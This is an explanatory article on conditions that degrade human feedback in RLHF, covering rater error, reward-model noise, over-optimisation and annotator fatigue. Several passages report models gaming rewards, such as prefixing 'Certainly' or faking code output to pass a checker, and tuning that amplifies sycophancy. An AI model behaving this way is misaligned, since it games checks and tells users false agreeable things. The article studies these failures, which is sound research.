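# Conditions that quietly degrade the quality of human feedback on AI outputs

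## How human judgments train an AI system

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, then learns from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they liked. The people who compare answers are raters, whether or not they are paid.

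Fatigue, lack of time, a persuasive answer on an unfamiliar subject, or a badly designed screen can change which answer a rater picks, and the data doesn't show which picks were affected. The harm depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or tend in the same direction, because averaging over many judgments cancels only the random ones.

Developers rely on raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The intuition behind the method, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. That is often true, but it assumes that the rater can tell good answers from bad ones.

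### From one label to a tuned model

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is short and says that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure medicines and strain the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist first. Answer B is longer and warmer, and says the combination is fine. A rater reads both and picks B, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

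Raters usually record both which answer they prefer and how strongly. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, they used an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B, with no midpoint for a tie. Other interfaces offer five points with a tie in the middle. Before training, developers generally reduce the rating to which answer won, so a strong preference for B and a slight one produce the same label. The label is also only relative, and as Lambert points out, both answers in a pair may be wrong.

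The developer gathers many such labels and trains a second model on them, the reward model, which reads any answer and gives it a number. The link between labels and numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

`P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))`

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A. r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises 2.718... to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores one point higher, it is 0.73, and if A scores three points higher, it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, so no score marks the point where an answer becomes acceptable.

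Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit raters' choices. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, which gives B a 27% chance of winning, but the rater chose B. The training procedure measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice (about 1.31 here, compared with 0.31 if the rater had chosen A). It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error, which raises B's score and lowers A's. Because the reward model works from the text of the answers, the adjustment also raises the scores of other answers that resemble B.

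In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The rater's one-minute judgment on the ibuprofen question now has a small influence on replies to questions the rater never saw.

The mathematics rests on assumptions that raters do not always meet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms, such as that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, since preferences change over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. Bradley-Terry models also suit contests in which players meet repeatedly, whereas preference datasets compare each answer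 with very few others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, provide a theoretical basis for using Bradley-Terry anyway, but say it is unclear why it carries over to language models.

### What the developer wants, what raters approve, what the model learns

The term "human preferences" can obscure the differences between what the developer wants, what the rater approves and what the reward model learns. OpenAI's 2022 instructions to the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The rater in the ibuprofen case approved an answer that was not truthful. The reward model learns whatever features of the text best predict approval.

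Those features can be crude. Dzieza and Field (2025) write in *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge, that models easily learn tricks such as telling users they have made an excellent point, but less easily learn habits such as checking facts against reliable sources. According to Lambert, a reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the screen the rater used. A reward model can therefore predict approval very accurately and still be a poor guide to what the developer wanted.

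### Kinds of error

Identifying a mistaken label requires comparing it with a gold label, which is a judgment taken as correct. Gold labels come from either an objective test or careful experts working without a time limit.

Random error consists of mistakes that fall in either direction. If five raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and adding raters raises that figure. Even with a single label per pair, training the reward model averages out some of the error, because it fits one set of parameters to all the labels.

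Systematic error pushes judgments in a consistent direction. Raters who favour the longer answer, whether or not it is right, all err towards length, and a thousand more labels from them only reinforce that bias. Shared error occurs when many raters make the same mistake on the same item. It often comes from a systematic bias, but a popular misconception can also mislead nearly everyone on one question and have no effect on the next. Majority voting makes shared error worse. If each rater has only a 40% chance of being right on a misleading item, a majority vote of five raters is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

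When raters disagree over values, there is no gold label to compare their choices with. Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading chatbots, one in neat rhyming couplets and one looser. A reader can prefer either without making a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish this kind of disagreement from error. If 60 of 100 raters choose poem A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.41, whether the raters have firm but opposing tastes or A is correct and the other 40 made a mistake.

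### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

Many rating tasks ask for a verdict on a single answer. A rater can do badly at this through a weak eye for mistakes, or through a readiness to approve, and the remedies differ. Take 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong, and three imaginary raters:

| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | False positive rate |
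|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, no lean | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80 of 100 | 20% |
| Equally able, leans to approval | 46 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 76 of 100 | 40% |
| Less able, no lean | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70 of 100 | 30% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct. The approving rater accepts twice as many wrong answers as the able, neutral one, but is only four points less accurate overall because they also accept more of the right answers. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate ability from leaning. It measures ability as z(share of right answers accepted) minus z(false positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Both of the able raters score about 1.7, and the less able one scores about 1.0.

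Raters who tend to approve of any answer do less damage when they compare two answers, because they favor both equally. A tendency to approve of confident or long answers still skews the comparison when the two answers differ in confidence or length.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Without gold labels, a common check is to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often several people give the same item the same label. Two people who click at random will sometimes match, so analysts usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters each accept 70% of answers, they would be expected to match on 58% by chance, so if they match on 79%, kappa is 0.5.

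Agreement measures whether raters respond to the same thing, but not whether that thing is quality. Two raters who always pick the longer answer match on every pair, so their kappa is 1. If the longer answer is better in 60 pairs out of 100, both raters are wrong about the other 40. The goldfish poems show the opposite case, where agreement may be low even though no rater has made a mistake.

### Who rates AI outputs in 2026

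Under the older crowdsourcing model, large numbers of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Scale AI later built its own platform for similar tasks. Rating chatbots still employs many people. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) repeats the Guardian's finding that thousands of workers, contracted through Hitachi's subsidiary GlobalLogic, rate and moderate the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries.

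The most detailed recent account of such work is Cox's (2026) *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media report based on leaked documents, which describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. According to one guide, replies should grasp the user's intent, give accurate help and sound "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training the chatbot to flatter less. The contractor's summary matters for the quality of the ratings because the contractor did not write the prompt and judges the replies against a guess at what the user meant. Sometimes a short summary of the user's past chats helps with the guess. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly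 reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic also uses human review for users who opt in, and that Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

Much of the money has moved to credentialed professionals. Platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more. Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training has climbed to nearly $1 billion, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Many of these experts write rubrics, lists of criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt. One rubric that OpenAI published, for a prompt about an unresponsive neighbour, gives credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and has 16 further criteria.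 People in the trade told Dzieza and Field that refining one rubric can take ten hours or more, and that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. The expert decides once, in advance, how answers should be graded, and an automated grader can apply that decision to any number of them, so a badly chosen criterion produces the same error every time.

Ordinary users also give feedback by clicking a thumb up or down, or by choosing between two replies shown side by side. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT in which the replies are so similar that the choice can provide little information. Companies use some of these clicks for training and others only to compare models.

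Teams without the budget or contacts to commission human preference data often have AI models judge outputs instead. For mathematics or strict formatting rules, a program can build preference pairs by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI preferences went into their latest models.

Developers publish very little about how they collect human feedback. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it; NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI released the InstructGPT instructions but later took them down. A data contract of around $500,000 might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches, but outsiders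 rarely learn what was wrong with them. Most measurements of how working conditions affect judgment therefore come from crowdsourcing experiments, annotation projects, survey research and studies of people in other monitoring jobs.

### What makes a condition quiet

A buyer of preference labels can monitor inter-rater agreement, the pass rate on gold questions (tasks with known answers hidden among the rest), and the reward model's accuracy on labels held back from training. A rater who clicks at random lowers all three, so a careful buyer will notice.

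A condition is quiet when it makes judgments worse without changing these figures. Suppose most raters on the ibuprofen question know no pharmacology and prefer the warm, wrong answer. They mostly agree with each other, and they pass the gold questions, which any attentive person can answer correctly. The held-back labels come from the same people working under the same conditions, so a reward model that has learned to favour warmth predicts them well. Its measured accuracy may even go up, since warmth is easier to detect in a text than a drug interaction.

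## What random and systematic rating errors do to the trained model

Reward models can still work well when raters make many random errors. Researchers have reversed about a third of the labels in a preference dataset and still trained a model that usually picks the better answer. Even a mild bias does more damage if raters share it. Much of the difference follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the fraction of raters who prefer one answer to another into a gap between the two answers' scores.

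### Three worked cases

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. The formula fits that preference with a score gap of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. Now suppose that misclicks flip one label in five. A keeps four-fifths of its labels, or 64% of the total, and gains a fifth of B's, or another 4%, so the developer sees A win 68% of the time. The gap falls to 0.75, but A still scores higher.

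In general, flipping a share e of the labels multiplies A's distance from 50% by (1 − 2e). Here 30 points become 18. The factor stays positive until half the labels are wrong, so random flips below that rate shrink the gap without reversing it. The cost is that the developer needs more labels to be equally sure which answer is ahead:

| Labels flipped | Observed preference for A | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
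|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 3.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

In the second case the error is systematic. One answer is correct and hedged, and the other is wrong but confident. Raters can partly tell which is correct, and this alone would give the hedged answer a lead of 0.8 and 69% of comparisons. But the confident tone adds 1.2 to the wrong answer's score, so it leads by 0.4 and raters prefer it about 60% of the time. The majority favours the wrong answer about 97% of the time with 100 labels, and almost always with 1,000.

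A bias can matter even if it affects only some of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgments shift under stress. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, one answer in an evenly matched pair is preferred 53% of the time instead of 50%, which adds 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' reward scores. Training can magnify this small change because developers usually tune a chatbot to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the extra 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.05, the odds rise elevenfold. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a real chatbot.

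The third case concerns shared error. Ten raters judge the same pair, and their errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they all learned the same misconception. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent raters such a group is worth with the formula

`n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ)`

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation. Ten raters are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of them is worth more than 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3.

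The correlation among people who rate chatbots is unknown, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, but researchers have measured it for AI models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about two independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In one of that paper's examples, a preference was statistically significant when the analysis treated 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors. When a procedure collects votes until one side has a set lead, correlation can also end the voting too early. This happened in simulations for *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021), where the quality of the results differed from the prediction by about 0.08 at a correlation of 0.3.

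Collecting labels on more topics helps when raters' shared misconceptions differ from topic to topic, but not when raters all prefer confident answers whatever the topic.

### Training on labels swapped on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of random label flips on 160,800 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained two reward models at each level, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Each model then scored 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels.

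The average margin between the preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily, halving at 16.3% corruption in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one. The formula predicts halving at about 22% for a pair like the one in the first case, so these results are roughly what random error should produce.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, was much less sensitive. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so most of the gap between two scores can disappear before accuracy changes. A developer tracking only accuracy would probably overlook a 0.9-point drop, but at 10% corruption the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without corruption. Some of that may be ordinary variation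 between training runs, but the figure rose to 20% at 30% corruption and 44% at 50%.

Corruption made the models unsure more than it made them confidently wrong. Confident, correct judgments fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at 50% corruption, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

As the labels became less informative, the scores depended more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. At 50% corruption, where the labels carried no information, it fell to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero. But the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation that Wu reports as 0.39.

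The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate run, on the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. In the smaller model, swapping the close pairs reversed 40% of the test judgments and swapping the clear ones reversed 23%, compared with 20% for random swaps at the same rate. Wu attributes this to close pairs supplying a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. People are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but the test is harsher than real rating because Wu reversed every one, while a rater who guesses gets about half of them right.

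In the last part of the experiment, a chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. Wu then scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. Selection by the clean model raised that score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as corruption increased. At 50% corruption the gain was about zero, no better than picking an answer at random.

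Meanwhile, the corrupted model's score for its chosen answer kept rising with the number of candidates. This would happen even if the scores were random numbers, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of four. A developer who looks only at the reward model's score would therefore see steady progress where there is none. The experiment probably overstates how good the clean model is, because that model was also used as the judge and was trained on imperfect human labels. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, which would have changed the chatbot itself.

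### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Optimising answers too hard against a reward model's score can make them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human labels, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score rose throughout, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

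For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the formula

`R = d(α - βd)`

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a d of about 1.8. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5 and return to its starting value at d = 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, `R = d(α - β log d)`. More labels gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

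Random error in the reward cannot easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of quality. Whatever the noise level, selecting for higher proxy scores never lowers expected quality in this setup. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore concluded that the decline requires either a different kind of noise or some other failure. The gold model had labelled every pair by its own scores without error, so the mistakes came from what the proxies learned. Over-optimisation can occur even with perfect labels, and biased labels add to it.

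In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best true reward a developer can reach grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the square root rises by only 41%. The pattern held when they added random error that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser and they suspect that noisy labels need larger datasets. They tested only random errors, so the result does not cover raters whose errors consistently lean one way.

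Over-optimisation also affects methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed.

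Optimisation can amplify bias in the labels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed raters who favour answers that agree with the user. They assumed unlimited labels, which removes random error. They proved that tuning makes agreement with false beliefs more common when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as the direction. If raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 on nine pairs in ten and correction by 95 to 5 on the tenth, correction still gets the higher average reward.

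They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so it can make a chatbot more or less truthful depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

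### How much random noise training can absorb

Several studies suggest that label errors are less of a concern. For *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. Performance largely held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. As in Wu's experiment, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but did not reverse. The noise also made one model's confidence more realistic, because the model was overconfident when trained on clean labels.

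With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would still keep 71% of it.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar resilience on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models where guessing scores about 0.5. A model scored 0.804 after training with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones, 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532 with all replaced. A random label is correct about half the time, so replacing half the labels flips only about a quarter of them.

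Rating noise seems to harm the tuned chatbot more than the reward model's accuracy suggests. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained models to summarise text and hold conversations, then measured how often the tuned model's answer beat the original's (the win rate). Below 30% noise, each extra ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. They cite an earlier finding that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences disagree with a reference judgment, and the upper end of that range is close to where performance starts to fall quickly.

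Studies of automatic checkers, which mark a model's answers right or wrong during training, offer a parallel to human rating errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers' mistakes. In one, a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of its questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct verdicts. But another model collapsed at 30%, and in a separate study, flipping only 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Tolerance of random error depends on the model and the training method, so a developer can't assume that an error rate that was safe elsewhere will be safe again.

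### Why that tolerance does not extend to systematic error

Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm at the same rate. One kind flipped labels at random, one made mistakes more likely on close pairs, and one added random amounts to the answers' scores. None of the three favoured longer, warmer or more confident answers, so the study did not test whether biased labels do more harm than unbiased ones at the same error rate.

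Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using an automatic checker in place of human raters, and planted errors in the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker systematically rejected correct answers in a particular format, this also only delayed learning, because the models learned to use another format.

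Accepting bad answers was worse. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving too early, because it got full reward whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like computer code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

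The initial error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, the checker accepted any wrong answer within a certain distance of the true one, above or below. When Egashira and colleagues limited the accepted errors to one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the training results got worse. Human raters usually compare answers instead of passing or failing them, so the collapse may not carry over at the same scale. But the mechanism requires only a feature that the model can easily produce and that earns reward without improving the answer, such as a confident tone.

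Random error can also become systematic if it affects one quality more than another. Suppose a careful rater's choices imply that being correct is worth 1.4 points and being longer is worth 0.8, so a short, correct answer beats a long, wrong one by 0.6. A tired rater checks the facts haphazardly, which cuts the value of correctness to 0.7, but can still see at a glance which answer is longer. The long, wrong answer now wins by 0.1, so the labels favour length even though the rater's factual mistakes are random.

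## Fatigue and drift over long rating work

A long rating job can change a rater's judgments in several ways. The rater's attention may lapse within a session. The rater may start taking shortcuts because full effort has become hard to sustain, or may apply a different standard in the fourth week than in the first. Distressing material may also change what the rater likes in an answer. These processes can occur together, but they cause different errors in the labels.

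### Attention within a session

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline Mackworth found. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

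Observers may start to miss more targets because they have become less able to detect them or because they have set a stricter threshold for reporting them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, and researchers have argued since 1963 about which one occurs. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter threshold and no loss of ability, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of ability. One early proposal was that rapid streams of events reduce ability, while slow ones mainly shift the threshold. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes.

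When a rater becomes less able to spot mistakes in a chatbot's answers, they miss more mistakes and also flag more correct answers as wrong. A rater who starts to require stronger evidence before reporting a mistake will instead approve more answers, including wrong ones, so their errors systematically favor approval.

The largest test in real work comes from breast screening, where experts search for rare targets for hours. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, each read by two of 360 experts. The cancer detection rate did not change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. But the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.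 In one arm of the trial, the two experts read the cases in opposite orders and both still recalled fewer women as they went on, so case order does not explain the fall.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' ability stayed the same while their threshold for recall rose and they ended each search sooner. These changes made them more accurate overall because only about 1% of the women had cancer, so most of the avoided recalls were false alarms. In a Norwegian programme, by contrast, recalls of healthy women fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and cancers detected fell by 5%. A similar shift could help a rater who had been flagging too many good answers, but do harm if many answers contained real mistakes.

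Breaks partly reset the threshold. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, had 45 screeners read 40 scans, which took 106 minutes on average. Those without a break rated their fatigue at 44%, and those with one rated it at 33%. It is less clear that breaks improve accuracy. *Take a break*, which studied two-hour sessions of the same kind, found no significant effect, perhaps because the readers were experienced and there were few cases.

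Some people lose accuracy quickly. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), 18 people labelling small pictures lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of 200 trials, while others stayed accurate on the same pictures. Some of the 18 still passed at least three-quarters of their attention checks. These 18 are the worst cases in the dataset, so their decline doesn't represent the average rater's.

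A popular explanation for such declines is "decision fatigue", the idea that making choices uses up a limited mental resource. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the underlying theory, ego depletion, in 1998. In 2016 a joint replication by 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero, though Baumeister objected to the task they used. The best-known example from outside the laboratory is also disputed. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. The same objection applies to any fall in ratings over a session unless the researchers shuffle or reverse the items.

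### Doing just enough

Raters can start satisficing, or giving responses that are just good enough to move on, while they are still alert. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for satisficing in millions of labels that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk produced over three to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing parts of images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them. Workers who checked other people's answers took about a quarter less time per item by the end, and their agreement with the majority rose slightly.

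A few workers took a shortcut by writing descriptions so general that they suited almost any picture. Hata and colleagues put the share of such workers at about 7% for descriptions and 2% for questions. The descriptions were true, so they passed the accuracy check and could be detected only by their repetitive wording.

In a separate experiment, 1,134 workers faced an acceptance threshold of either 70% or 96% on gold questions. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every condition, although the lenient threshold should have produced worse work if people did only what the job required. Workers who scored below the threshold tended to leave. Where it was strict and visible, 200 of 267 stopped once their score dropped below it.

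This is good evidence that months of simple work need not reduce quality, but these workers could stop whenever they felt tired, and a contractor with a shift to finish cannot. Hata and colleagues also plotted accuracy over each person's whole time on the project, so the plots would not show a decline within each day that workers recovered from overnight. Practice may also hide fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session.

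The kind of error depends on the shortcut: guessing adds random error, while always picking the longer answer adds systematic error.

### Falling agreement in the Setswana study

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement between annotators through an entire project in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 at their own pace, without seeing each other's labels. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels.

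The overall kappa was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent. But kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. Publishing only the overall figure would have hidden this decline.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun to label tweets without paying attention. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a somewhat more uniform batch of tweets would also lengthen the runs. Even an attentive rater would produce runs averaging about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order with the final dataset's mix of about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive.

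Faster labeling did not explain the fall in agreement either. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for a tweet:

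| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues think people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly, with no sessions in between to shift their standards. Drifting standards could explain the lower figure beyond a day, but they do not easily explain the drop after the first minute or the lack of a further drop between the two middle groups.

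Coordination is a plausible alternative explanation. All three students labeled each of 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they must have worked through long stretches almost in step. They may only have started at the same time, but they may also have sat together and talked, which software cannot prevent by hiding labels. A kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for three people separating negative from neutral in tweets that are often ironic. If they conferred, the early agreement figures were inflated and the later ones are closer to what independent raters achieve. The shared live sessions that Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend would then raise agreement without improving the labels.

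The timing of the project makes other causes hard to rule out. The average gap between students was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from boredom, fatigue and other changes over the project. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help to separate them. The fifth batch also coincided with assignment deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with end-of-semester preparation. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this pressure as the reason the students spread out their work, but it could also have made them less careful. Harder tweets seem a less likely cause, since agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software recognised it as Setswana, although neither of these measures irony.

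Without gold labels, it is impossible to tell from the fall in agreement whether random or systematic errors grew. The students disagreed most often over negative versus neutral, with 1,448 pairs of conflicting labels compared with 420 for positive versus neutral. These disagreements would be random errors if they came from carelessness, but systematic errors if each student had settled on a different boundary between negative and neutral.

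### The same rater, asked twice

Repeating items can distinguish a change in one rater's judgement from a difference between raters. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used this check in a study of whether the phrase "rather than" annoys readers of research papers. Two of the authors labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase in two batches, and 80 items from early in the batches were repeated later in disguised form. One rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", with no clear trend in either direction.

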